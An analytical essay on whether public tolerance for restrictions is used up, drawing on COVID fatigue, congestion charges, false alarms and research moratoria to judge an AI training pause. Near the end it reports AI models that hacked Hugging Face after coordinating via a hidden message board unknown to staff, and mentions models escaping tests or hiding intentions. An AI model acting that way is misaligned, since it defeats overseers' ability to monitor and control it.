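Michie and colleagues doubted that fatigue was making people break the rules, but thought it might make them angry with whoever they held responsible. Jørgensen, Bor and colleagues (2022) tested that idea in *Pandemic fatigue fueled political discontent during the COVID-19 pandemic*, using 49,116 survey responses from Denmark, Sweden, the UK, the United States, Italy, France, Germany and Hungary. They surveyed about 500 people in each country once or twice a month from September 2020 to July 2021.

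The researchers measured fatigue by asking people how far they agreed that they couldn't keep up with the restrictions for much longer. Fatigue rose by about 6 points out of 100 every six months, after adjusting for deaths and the strictness of the rules. It was about 3 points higher when rules were much stricter, and about 2 points lower when many more people were dying. Long unbroken stretches of strict rules were especially tiring.

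The researchers then compared fatigue with six kinds of political discontent. They did this in two ways. First they compared the most fatigued people with the least fatigued. Then they looked at people who had answered more than once, to see whether a person's views changed when their fatigue did. The table shows both results in points on a 100-point scale:

| Attitude | Most fatigued people compared with least fatigued | Same person going from least to most fatigued |
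|---|---|---|
| Thought the government's response was too extreme | +39.5 | +11.6 |
| Worried about their democratic rights | +36.2 | +9.3 |
| Thought the government was hiding important facts about the virus | +29.1 | +3.1 |
| Supported protests against government policy | +27.6 | +8.7 |
| Distrusted the government | +14.2 | +3.8 |
| Wanted a strong leader | −3.7 | −1.4 (could be chance) |

The second column is much better evidence that fatigue causes discontent, because someone who has always distrusted politicians may also find restrictions unbearable, which would inflate the first column but not the second. The effects in the second column are between a tenth and a third as large as those in the first, but most are clearly above zero. The researchers also checked whether discontent led to fatigue and found little sign that it did.

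The results suggest that fatigue did little damage to average trust. If going from no fatigue to complete fatigue raises distrust by 3.8 points, then the 6 points of fatigue that built up in six months would raise distrust by only about 0.2 points and opposition to the restrictions by about 0.7. These may be underestimates, because a single survey question is a rough measure of fatigue, and about half of the repeat respondents were Danes, whose government was relatively well trusted. But even effects several times larger would explain only a small fall in national trust.

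But averages can hide large changes in a few people. Jørgensen and colleagues found that loneliness predicted fatigue far more strongly than any other factor they examined. Someone who lived alone and saw nobody for months could have become much more fatigued, and much angrier, than the average person did.

Fatigue also stopped rising in most of the countries around April 2021. In Germany and Italy it fell as the rules were loosened. The Danish and German researchers who built the fatigue scale had found a similar pattern. Michael Bang Petersen, who led the project, concluded that governments should tighten and loosen restrictions as needed instead of keeping them constant. He argued in Aarhus University's *Pandemic fatigue fuelled political mistrust across Europe and the United States* that people can keep up with restrictions when they are necessary, and that easing them in between helps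 prevent fatigue. His advice fits the comparison to a muscle that recovers with rest, but the study didn't compare countries that followed it with countries that didn't.

### An adviser who broke the rules

On 22 May 2020, two British newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's most senior aide, had broken lockdown rules. He had travelled 420 km to his family's estate with his child and his wife, who was suspected of having COVID-19. Other officials caught breaking the rules had quickly apologised and resigned. Cummings did neither, and the government defended him.

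Researchers at University College London were already asking people every week how confident they were in the government's handling of the pandemic. For *The Cummings effect* (Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, 2020), they analysed 220,755 responses that 40,597 people gave between 24 April and 11 June. People in England rated the UK government, while people in Scotland and Wales rated their own governments, which set their own lockdown rules.

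Confidence in government began to fall in England on 22 May and fell fastest around 25 May, when Cummings defended himself on television. There was no similar fall in Scotland or Wales. Tiredness with lockdown should have lowered confidence there too, since the Scottish and Welsh governments were keeping their restrictions for longer. People in England were also as confident as before in the health service and in being able to get food and medicine, so they had not become more pessimistic about everything. By mid-June, confidence in the UK government had not recovered.

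Confidence in the government had also dropped in England earlier that month, after it announced on 10 May that it would begin to ease the lockdown. The Scottish and Welsh leaders called the plan risky and kept their rules, and their ratings held steady. In these weeks at least, a government lost more trust by relaxing restrictions than its neighbours did by keeping them.

The effect on behaviour is less certain. People had already been following the guidelines a little less each week before the story broke. In the three weeks afterwards, adherence fell more in England than in Scotland and Wales. That could be because people saw no reason to obey rules that the prime minister's adviser had ignored. But England was also reopening sooner, with new and vaguer advice, so people there may have been less sure what to do.

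The story may also have done so much harm because people already resented the government. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2020) thought the story was a "last straw" for a public that had less trust in the government than people elsewhere in Britain and had seen people with big houses and gardens make rules for people without them.

The affair may have damaged adherence, but English adults again kept their contacts low in later lockdowns. People who thought less of the government evidently still stayed at home, perhaps more to protect themselves and their families than to obey ministers.

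### Trust also depended on how the pandemic was going

Trust in the government kept rising and falling in England after the first wave. *Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19* found that trust was lowest in the winter of 2020, just before the third lockdown, when cases were at their highest. It was highest in the spring of 2021, when cases were low, vaccination was under way and the government was starting to lift restrictions. Even then, fewer than half of respondents trusted the government to control the virus.

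Trust in government was higher after the third lockdown than before it, probably because the lockdown and the vaccines were working. This suggests that lockdowns did not in themselves reduce trust. Trust fell when ministers departed from scientific advice, when they lifted restrictions while cases were rising, and when politicians or their advisers broke the rules.

Rising deaths therefore made people less tired of the restrictions, as Jørgensen and colleagues found, but also less impressed with the government that had let the virus spread. A minister could be unpopular during a deadly wave while people were still willing to accept a lockdown.

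Australians also trusted their government more if they thought it was dealing with the virus effectively. *COVID-19 Conspiracies, Trust in Authorities, and Duty to Comply* describes a survey from the pandemic's first year that asked about several possible reasons for trust or distrust. Perceived effectiveness was the most strongly linked to trust, more than twice as strongly as fear of losing freedoms, a sense that the government was heavy-handed, or views of how fairly the police behaved. People who had lost their jobs trusted the government about as much as people who hadn't. Because everyone answered only once, some of the link could run the other way, since people who already trust a government are likely to think it effective.

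In the United States, some of the anger would have arisen without restrictions. Lackner and Sunde (2025) compared weekly figures on deaths, unemployment, mood and political protests. Deaths and job losses both made people more stressed, and stress was linked to more protests, particularly in poorer or politically divided places. Lockdowns caused some of the unemployment, and so did customers staying away for fear of the virus.

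Support for the restrictions held up better than trust in governments. One survey reviewed in *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* found that American support for social distancing fell between April and June 2020, then stayed level until November. On average, British people still supported every measure they were asked about, though less strongly as the first year of the pandemic went on.

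### What Australians would accept again

The Australian government's COVID-19 Response Inquiry, which reported in October 2024, found that most people did what leaders asked and that trust in government rose at first. Australia's pandemic plans before 2020 didn't include lockdowns, because officials wrongly believed that people wouldn't obey them.

By the second year, Australians were less willing to accept restrictions. The rules had helped keep outbreaks short and infections few, so people saw less need for them. The Inquiry concluded that restrictions may create more distrust the better they work and the longer they last. Bostrom has a similar worry about an AI pause.

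People also complained to the Inquiry that governments rarely published the advice behind their decisions, which made people feel that ministers didn't trust them with it. They said that states closed their borders to one another without explaining why their rules differed, and that officials granted too few exemptions to people in distress. But compulsory measures, above all vaccine mandates, did the most damage to trust. The Inquiry thinks resentment of the mandates has contributed to dangerously low uptake of vaccines that were never compulsory.

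The COVID-19 Response Inquiry concluded that many of the COVID-19 measures were "unlikely to be accepted by the population again".

That forecast deserves some caution, because officials made much the same prediction before the pandemic and people proved them wrong. The new prediction is better supported, since Australians now know what a lockdown is like. But they gave their views after the danger had passed, and people find restrictions easier to bear when many are dying. The forecast is most convincing for a milder disease, or one whose danger people couldn't see.

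### New Zealand's vaccine mandates

New Zealand kept the virus out for most of 2020 and 2021 with strict border controls and short lockdowns. Voters approved at first, and in October 2020 the governing Labour Party won half the party vote, the best result for any party there in decades.

The government later required vaccination for many jobs, including teaching and health care, and let other employers set their own requirements. In early 2022, protesters camped outside parliament for more than three weeks, many demanding an end to the mandates. A Royal Commission, the country's most formal kind of public inquiry, has since examined the whole response in two phases.

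In the first phase, which ended in November 2024, the commissioners concluded that mandates "wore away at what had initially been a united wall of public support" (Shepparton News). They thought introducing some requirements had been reasonable, but that the case for them weakened in early 2022, when the Omicron variant became dominant. Some covered too many people and lasted too long. The commissioners also warned that the damage to trust might make future pandemic responses harder (1News, 2024).

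New commissioners led the second phase, which covered February 2021 to October 2022. In their report, *Whītiki Aotearoa* (NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned, 2026), they judged that the country had done well overall but wrote that some people had "lost all faith in government and other institutions" and remained disengaged or even hostile.

Some of these people had lost a career. By July 2024, almost 25% of education workers who had declined the vaccine were out of work, compared with 11% of those vaccinated early, according to The Spinoff's *Covid-19 inquiry makes final findings on spending, mandates and lockdowns*. Ministers had assumed people would return to their jobs once the mandates ended, but nobody had checked whether they did. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the mandate clearly continued to affect many people after it ended.

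A lockdown restricts nearly everyone for a while, whereas a mandate mostly burdens the minority who refuse. This helps explain why mandates could leave such bitterness without most people turning against the response. It also means the Australian and New Zealand findings about mandates are weak evidence of how people would respond to another lockdown.

The second-phase commissioners still wanted governments to keep vaccine requirements as an option, used with great care. They were fairly sympathetic to Auckland's 107-day lockdown in 2021, but thought it could probably have ended somewhat sooner if ministers had prepared earlier for life after the elimination strategy. They recommended that governments present any future elimination strategy as temporary from the start. According to RNZ's *Lessons from the Covid-19 response inquiry*, decision-makers told them that resistance grew when people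 had no end date or other sign that the restrictions would finish.

The commissioners learned a great deal from more than 31,000 public submissions about what had angered people, but they could not learn how common the anger was, because people with strong feelings are more likely to write in. Politicians have also interpreted the findings in ways that suit them. The health minister, whose party was in opposition during the pandemic, said they showed that Auckland had stayed locked down for too long. The Labour leader, who had been the minister in charge, said they showed that the response had been robust.

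Labour's share of the vote fell to about 27% in New Zealand's 2023 election. Anger about mandates and lockdowns probably explains some of the fall, but the cost of living was also a major issue, and governments in many countries lost votes after prices rose. The two causes are hard to separate because the pandemic response was partly responsible for the higher prices. The Royal Commission found that the government and the central bank had stimulated the economy for too long during the pandemic, which added to inflation.

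### American states cut back health powers

By September 2021, the backlash in the United States had led at least 26 states to pass laws that permanently weakened public health powers, according to a count by Kaiser Health News, a health news service. The Washington Post put the number at 30 or more in March 2023, and nearly all of those states had Republican legislatures.

The laws vary widely. Ohio's lets the legislature cancel state health orders and stops local health boards from quarantining people who haven't been infected or exposed. The governor, himself a Republican, vetoed it, but legislators overrode him. Florida limited local emergency orders to seven days at a time and 42 days in total, and allowed the governor to cancel them. Montana barred most employers from treating workers differently because of their vaccination status, for any vaccine. Pennsylvania voters narrowly approved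 a state constitutional amendment that ends a governor's emergency declaration after 21 days unless the legislature extends it.

Some of these laws remove a power altogether, while others move it from health officials or governors to elected legislators. Under the second kind, a legislature can still keep a restriction it supports, and people may see that restriction as more legitimate because they had a say through their representatives. But legislators may take weeks to agree, which matters when infections are doubling every few days.

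Despite the laws, polls show that most Americans had not turned against the restrictions. In a Pew Research Center survey from October 2024, 44% of adults said the restrictions in their area had been about right and 18% said there should have been more. The other 38% said there should have been fewer, and Republicans were much more likely to say so than Democrats. In an earlier poll by Harvard's public health school and the de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity, 70% thought that requiring masks in shops and businesses had generally been a good idea, and 56% said the same of school closures, the least popular of the four policies in the poll.

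Partisanship probably explains much of the difference. Republican voters disliked the restrictions more, and Republicans controlled most of the legislatures that passed the laws. A determined group can be a minority nationally and still be a majority in 30 states. Some of the Pennsylvanians who voted for the amendment may also have thought that closing restaurants was right in 2020 but wanted elected politicians to make that decision next time.

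Other countries kept their legal powers even where trust had fallen. English ministers made most of their lockdown rules under a 1984 public health law that is still in force. New Zealand's commissioners recommended a permanent law setting out in advance a government's pandemic powers, including restrictions on movement and vaccine requirements, with clear limits and safeguards. They wanted parliament to debate it through the usual process, so that a future government wouldn't have to rush one through in an emergency.

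Trust in the English government recovered within months when the pandemic started going better, and fatigue levelled off or fell in most of the countries that Jørgensen and colleagues studied. The American laws, however, stay in force even after the public mood improves. To undo Pennsylvania's 21-day limit, legislators would have to pass another constitutional amendment in two successive sessions and then win approval in another statewide vote.

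## What do other rules, warnings and moratoria show?

Nearly everyone expected the COVID-19 restrictions to end, so they are a poor guide to how people feel about a lasting rule. Driving charges and smoking bans are a better guide, because researchers surveyed people before and after these rules began. Stockholm's congestion charge is especially useful because the city introduced it, stopped it and then brought it back.

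### Two rounds of charging in Stockholm

In January 2006 Stockholm began charging drivers to enter or leave the inner city on weekdays. Each crossing cost €1 to €2 depending on the time of day, with a maximum of €6 a day, according to *The Stockholm congestion charges*. Many people disliked both the charge and the way it came about. Before the 2002 election, the city's Social Democratic mayor had promised not to introduce road tolls. The Green Party then demanded a full-scale trial in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government, and got it.

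The trial ended on 31 July 2006. In September, 53% of the city's voters chose to keep the charge, and it returned about a year later. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, compared six surveys that asked people how they would vote on it. The table leaves out those who didn't know:

| Survey | Stage | Would vote for the charge |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Trial planned | 43% |
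| 2005 | Just before the trial | 34% |
| April 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| December 2007 | Four months after the charge returned | 65% |
| 2010 | Charge permanent | 67% |
| 2011 | Charge permanent | 68% |

Stockholm therefore had the same restriction twice, with a gap between the two rounds and no virus to change the level of danger. Support was 12 points higher four months into the second round than four months into the first. The later survey covered only the city, where support was usually about 3 points higher than in the wider county, so the real rise was probably nearer 9 points.

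If the first round had used up public tolerance, support should have been lower in the second. Instead it rose, which is what we would expect if tolerance grows with experience. But voters had approved the second round, while the first began with a broken promise, so some of the rise may have come from greater legitimacy.

### Why people came round to the charge

Most commentators attribute public support for the charge to its results. Traffic into and out of the inner city fell by about 22%, and congestion by 30 to 50%. But Eliasson found that belief in the charge's benefits rose only slightly when the charge began and had fallen back to about its 2004 level by 2010, while support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point.

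The charge also turned out to be easier to live with than people had feared. The packed trains, jammed ring roads and technical failures they had expected didn't happen. Many drivers hardly noticed that they were driving less. Their survey answers implied that they had cut their car trips across the boundary by 5 to 10%, when private trips had fallen by about 30%. Among drivers who paid often, support rose from 15% to 53%. But support also rose among people without a car, who had never had to worry about paying.

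A third explanation is that people tend to prefer whatever they already have, and after the trial the change would have been getting rid of the charge rather than introducing it. People also forgot that they had changed their minds. In 2006, 29% said they had become more positive about the charge that year, but only 13% said so when a survey asked about the same period a year later.

Eliasson thinks the best explanation is that the debate became less heated. Before the trial, supporters talked about saving the environment, and opponents about freedom and broken promises. Support fell most among car owners who would hardly ever pay, perhaps because the campaign for the charge made them feel ashamed of driving. After the referendum, when the charge had become an ordinary question of transport policy, the centre-right parties that had opposed it brought it back and put the revenue towards a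 new motorway.

Public opinion in Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge, was similar to opinion in Stockholm before the trial. This makes it less likely that support for a charge was simply rising everywhere.

Ireland's ban on smoking in workplaces, including pubs, followed a similar course after it began in March 2004. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues surveyed Irish smokers shortly before the ban and again after it began. The share who supported a total ban in pubs rose from 13% to 46%, and in restaurants from 45% to 77%. These smokers now had to go outside to smoke, but that soon becomes routine, like wearing a mask, and they could enjoy the cleaner indoor air too.

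An AI pause of a few months would give people much less time to get used to it. Stockholm's congestion charge had majority support within four months, but it also made a difference people could see on the street. Few people would notice a halt in AI training, which should make a pause easy to tolerate but would give them little reason to start liking it.

### Rules that people tried and rejected

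Experience of a policy doesn't always win people over. London introduced a congestion charge in 2003, and according to Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*, most of the opposition disappeared once the charge was working. In February 2007 the city extended the charge west into Kensington and Chelsea. A new mayor, Boris Johnson, consulted the public about the extension in 2008, and 69% of those who replied wanted to scrap it. The share among the wider public was probably lower, because people who answer a consultation tend to feel strongly. Johnson scrapped the extension at the end of 2010, after nearly four years.

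Gothenburg, Sweden's second-largest city, introduced a congestion charge like Stockholm's in January 2013. In a referendum the next year, 57% voted against it, but the city kept it because the revenue was helping to pay for a large package of transport projects. Surveys found that support had still risen after the charge began, though from a lower starting point than in Stockholm.

The Netherlands banned smoking in bars and restaurants in 2008, but many owners of small bars openly defied the law, and a new government exempted bars with no employees. The exemption ended a few years later, after the country's supreme court ruled against it.

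Asking voters to approve a policy before they have tried it is also risky. Edinburgh held a vote on its proposed congestion charge in 2005, before anyone had paid it, and about three-quarters of voters said no. Transport & Environment, which campaigns for cleaner transport, contrasts this with Stockholm, where people tried the charge before voting. If Stockholm had voted in 2005, when support was at 34%, its voters would probably have rejected the charge too.

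Politicians usually introduce charges where they think they can survive the public's anger, so the successful cases may make the method look better than it is. Still, in several cities support fell before the charge began and rose afterwards. A poll taken just before a pause could therefore be a misleading guide to how people would feel a few months into it.

### How much harm a false alarm does

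People might also treat an AI pause as a warning, and take the next one less seriously if no danger followed.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) looked for this effect in American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. It compared places by their false-alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (roughly a typical difference between places), a tornado killed 12 to 29% more people and injured 14 to 32% more, other things being equal.

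That is a large effect in human terms, but false alarms don't stop people from responding altogether. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and many people still take shelter. Simmons and Sutter also estimated that just issuing fewer warnings wouldn't have saved lives, because missing more tornadoes would have offset the gain in trust.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people, within a month of a severe storm, what they had done when they heard the warning. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or otherwise protected themselves, yet they didn't seem to know that they lived in such counties. About 65% of participants rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from "never" (1) to "very frequent" (10), although in most areas more than half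 of the warnings were false.

It is hard to see how false alarms could reduce people's trust without their noticing. People may copy cautious or careless neighbours without counting the alarms themselves, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way. *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which reports four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, found no link between a county's false-alarm ratio and whether people took protective action. So the effect may be smaller than the casualty figures suggest, or limited to certain places. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that the National Weather Service did conclude that false alarms had played a part in Joplin, Missouri, where a tornado killed about 160 people in 2011.

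An experiment avoids the problem of differences between counties, because researchers decide how many false alarms each person receives. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), 354 students played the part of a company that salts a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt before a freeze brought a $5,000 penalty. At those prices, salting saves money on average whenever the chance of freezing is above 20%.

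Most of the students received a computer's advice on whether to salt. With the 20% threshold, 29 of the computer's 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms, compared with 38 of 56 with a lower threshold. Students who got the extra nine false alarms followed the advice less, trusted it less and made worse decisions. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that the effect was moderate and that the researchers called false alarms "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings.

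Even the best possible advice in this game produced false alarms 64% of the time. Good advice will produce frequent false alarms whenever a disaster would be much worse than the precaution against it. A government that paused AI each time the chance of catastrophe reached one in five would usually find afterwards that no catastrophe would have happened without the pause, even if every pause had been the right decision.

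### What softens the effect

LeClerc and Joslyn tried two remedies. Raising the computer's threshold to reduce false alarms did not significantly change whether students followed its advice. Telling students the probability of freezing along with the advice helped much more. A student who hears "there is a 25% chance of ice, so salt the roads" isn't surprised when the roads don't freeze. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) likewise advises agencies to be open with the public, which can limit scepticism after a false alarm.

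The reason for the error also matters. Many of the people Trainor and colleagues surveyed distinguished between a reasonable warning about a storm that changed course and a warning with no good cause. Some suspected forecasters of lying in the second case. An AI company that paused after its model broke out of a test environment would have a reason that outsiders could check. A pause over a danger that nobody had yet observed would be harder to defend.

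The order of events can matter too, since a false alarm may do more harm when it comes before any genuine one. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, drivers received alerts that an emergency vehicle was approaching. Those whose first alert was genuine took an average of 1.6 seconds to respond. Those whose first alert was false took 8.5 seconds to respond to the genuine one that followed. Their response time fell to 4 seconds on the next genuine alert, about the same as for drivers who had received a genuine alert before the false one.

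People forgive a false alarm more easily when it disrupts them little. After a 2025 earthquake in Turkey, Google asked people who had received a warning through its Android system how helpful it was. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (2026) found that people who had felt no shaking weren't especially likely to call the alert unhelpful. About 70% of the unhelpful ratings were for alerts that came during or after the shaking. People minded a late warning more than an unnecessary one, but a phone alert takes only a few seconds of someone's time, so it doesn't test their patience much.

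Evacuating from a hurricane is much more trouble. In 1996 South Carolina's governor ordered people to leave the coast for Hurricane Bertha and again, less than two months later, for Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) describes a survey, conducted with Susan Cutter, of 271 residents of two coastal towns, Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach. It found that 42% had evacuated for Bertha and 60% for Fran, so the first needless evacuation didn't stop people from leaving the second time. The increase is probably because Fran was the stronger storm.

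When Dow and Cutter asked about the next hurricane, about a fifth of residents said they wouldn't leave. Only a few of these blamed the false alarms. Most thought their homes were safe, and 81% of them had stayed home for both storms anyway.

Residents had little faith in officials, though. Among those who said their decision would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2% mentioned orders from the governor or local authorities. They wanted to know the storm's strength and path, and more people named the Weather Channel as their most reliable source than named the governor's office. Dow saw this as a loss of official credibility, but the survey had no earlier figures for comparison, so it can't show that the two evacuations caused such a loss.

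Two false alarms may also be too few to show how people respond to a longer series. After further evacuation orders in 2016 and 2018, officials estimated that only 15 to 40% of people in the evacuation zones around Myrtle Beach left for Hurricane Dorian in 2019, SCETV reported. Nobody has established why so few left. In Carnation, Washington, a siren is supposed to warn residents of a dam failure, when waiting to leave could be fatal. Repeated false alarms have left some residents inclined to wait and find out whether the danger is real, according to Nautilus.

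### When prevention works and looks needless

A restriction that works, as an AI pause might, can remove the evidence that it was needed. Tornado warnings don't have this problem, because they have no effect on the weather and anyone can check afterwards whether a tornado came.

Engineers feared that the millennium bug would make many older computers fail when 1999 became 2000, because those computers stored years as two digits. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax. Their suspicion had some basis, because countries that prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. But those countries benefited from software that engineers elsewhere had already fixed.

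Comparisons like this are the main way to tell a successful precaution from an unnecessary one, but a worldwide AI pause would leave no country still developing AI to compare with. Supporters would have to defend the pause with evidence of dangerous behaviour that researchers found in existing models.

Politicians have little to gain from preventing a disaster. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, though they estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. A leader who ordered an early AI pause might use up political capital and regain none, even if the pause worked perfectly.

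### The 1974 moratorium on gene splicing

Scientists and governments have halted risky research and technology several times. These cases are closer to an AI pause than a hurricane is. The best known began in July 1974, when a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to hold off on two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have combined DNA from animal viruses, including tumour-causing ones, with DNA that could multiply inside bacteria. The biologists feared that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people.

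The moratorium had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, researchers respected it. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work. They matched precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment and continued to rule out the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as experiments caused no harm.

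Some biologists later thought they had overreacted. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter. This is close to Bostrom's scenario of a pause that comes too early and then looks pointless, but biologists were still willing to stop again. In January 2012, researchers who had been modifying bird flu to spread between ferrets announced a 60-day halt, which ended up lasting about a year. In 2015, Berg and David Baltimore, who had also signed the 1974 letter, joined a group of scientists who urged their colleagues not to make babies from genetically edited embryos.

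The 1974 moratorium made later restraint easier, partly because it delayed only some experiments, by several months, and few people outside biology had to give anything up. It also drew public attention to the risk. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier kinds of recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT for about seven months, then allowed it under local safety rules.

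### The gain-of-function pause that came back

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. Virologists use it, for example, to learn which mutations would let a bird flu virus spread between people. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu in federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It also asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily.

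About 20 projects had to stop, though roughly half later received exemptions. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a panel to review risky proposals before funding them. In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to again suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government had a new policy.

This field has stopped some of its work three times in 13 years, counting the voluntary halt of 2012. The early pauses evidently didn't use up the willingness to pause again. They may have made the 2025 pause easier, since officials already had a name for the research and experience of cutting off its funding. But COVID-19 and the suspicion that the virus had escaped from a laboratory probably did much more to cause it.

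Political support for restraint grew between 2012 and 2025, but the researchers who had to stop work were no longer the ones asking for it. Virologists called the 2012 halt, while a president ordered the 2025 halt over the objections of many virologists.

### Germany's three months

Germany's nuclear moratorium lasted much longer than the government first announced. In autumn 2010, Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the country's nuclear power stations by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, it suspended that extension for three months and ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut down while experts reviewed safety. An eighth was already offline.

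None of the eight restarted. That summer, parliament voted by a large majority to close them permanently and to shut the other nine by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

A temporary halt had become a permanent ban, but the moratorium was only part of the reason. An earlier government had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and Merkel's extension was less than a year old, so the moratorium returned the country to a policy it had only just abandoned. Most Germans had also long disliked nuclear power.

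The ban also outlasted its popularity. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD in April 2023, as the last reactors were closing, 59% of Germans thought the shutdown was wrong. By then, reopening the older stations would have been very expensive. So the public may have no practical way to end a restriction it no longer supports.

### Do temporary halts end or become bans?

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher sceptical of a long pause, divided moratoria into those that authorities quickly lift and those that later become indefinite legal bans. He put recombinant DNA and the 2014 gain-of-function pause in the first group, and nuclear testing, human cloning and human embryo editing in the second. He also cited Germany as an example of a temporary halt that became permanent. Barnett thought there was a 10 to 50% chance that society would end up with indefinite restrictions that delayed advanced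 AI by more than a decade.

Several of these cases fit badly with the idea that an early pause uses up support for a later one. The gain-of-function pause lasted more than three years before it was lifted, and then it returned. Recombinant DNA research resumed, but under new, permanent safety rules.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and soon exploded the largest bomb ever built. The United States resumed within weeks of the Soviet Union, and there were more nuclear tests in 1962 than in any other year. But in August 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides, the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground.

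The nuclear testing moratorium that began in 1958 collapsed in 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed testing, yet the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a stronger agreement, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, within two years. The treaty still allowed underground tests, which made it much easier to sign because all three countries could continue to develop weapons. An AI treaty might need a similar exception, such as permission to keep using and studying existing models.

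Barnett's list of moratoria is too short to show how often they become permanent, and it includes only famous ones. His argument about AI relies less on the list than on his expectation that governments will extend a pause by default, because nobody can prove that a new system is safe, especially if it might be hiding its intentions.

Neither Asilomar nor Germany fits that reasoning well. The biologists at Asilomar couldn't prove their experiments were safe, but they restarted most of them because they had agreed on acceptable precautions. In Germany, a government commission reported in May 2011 that the country's reactors were fairly robust, though some of the older ones had little protection against a plane crash. The next month, parliament voted to close them all.

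## How far does the COVID evidence apply to AI?

A lockdown changes how nearly everyone lives, while a pause in AI training requires a few companies to leave some of their computers idle. Most of the evidence about pandemic fatigue comes from people who had to stay at home, keep their distance or close their businesses. This evidence can help predict tolerance for AI pauses only where a pause would strain people in a similar way.

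### Hardly anyone has to comply

Ordinary people should tolerate a training pause for longer than they tolerated lockdowns, because they would not have to keep following restrictions themselves. Inspectors could also monitor a few companies' data centres much more easily than police could monitor gatherings in every home.

A pause with few participants is easier to break than a lockdown. A lockdown could still work if one household ignored it, as long as most others obeyed, but one developer training in secret could build the model that the others had stopped to avoid. Each participant therefore has to trust the rest. Distancing declined least in countries where people generally trust strangers, and AI companies have less reason to trust their competitors than most people have to trust their neighbours. Without inspections, a developer might no longer be willing to stay paused as soon as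 it suspected a rival of cheating.

### Costs that most people never see

The harm from lockdowns was easy to see, because shops closed and families missed funerals. A training pause would harm the public mainly by delaying better models, and drugs they might have helped to find, by some months. People rarely miss a product they have never used, and nobody can identify the patients who would have recovered sooner. This too should make public tolerance of a pause last longer than tolerance of lockdowns did.

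This holds only if a pause leaves existing models available. If a government withdraws a model that people already work with, they notice the same day, and the loss grows as more people depend on AI.

The costs of a training pause fall mostly on developers, their investors and their suppliers. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little to lose or gain. If so, a pause could keep majority support for a year and still end because its opponents lobbied harder. Vaccine mandates are the nearest parallel from the pandemic, since they burdened a minority, and in Australia they damaged trust more than any other measure. An AI company has far more influence than a teacher who lost a job over a mandate, but attracts much less sympathy. AI companies could gain sympathy if patients came to believe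 that a pause was delaying their treatment.

### A danger with no daily count

During the pandemic, people could look up the previous day's deaths, and this visible danger renewed their tolerance for the rules after it had declined. Dutch support for the rules rose when hospital admissions rose, and in autumn 2020 people in many countries went back to keeping more distance, mainly because the virus was spreading.

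AI has no such figure. People learn about its dangers from occasional incidents, often late and without the details. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had worked together for months beforehand, leaving one another notes on a message board that staff didn't know about (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). In mid-August OpenAI still hadn't published a full technical account. Such patchy information makes it hard for people to tell whether the danger is rising or falling, so a long AI pause would lack what did most to revive support for COVID restrictions. This is a strong reason to expect tolerance for AI pauses to be less durable.

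However, people also knew they could relax when hospital admissions fell. Without a similar signal for AI, some people might keep supporting a pause after it had achieved its purpose.

A shared measure of what models can do might partly serve the purpose that death counts served during COVID. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, describes a plan to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help judge when a model has reached a safety threshold. OpenAI has decided to publish how its own scores changed over time. Regulators might find perplexity useful, but it measures ability rather than harm, so a change in the score is unlikely to alarm voters as a rise in deaths did.

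### Rivals gain, and the stakes rise

A country that locked down in 2020 didn't give its neighbours a lasting advantage, but an AI developer that pauses alone gives up some of its lead. Companies and governments will therefore tolerate a one-sided pause for much less time than they tolerated lockdowns, even if they don't grow tired of it.

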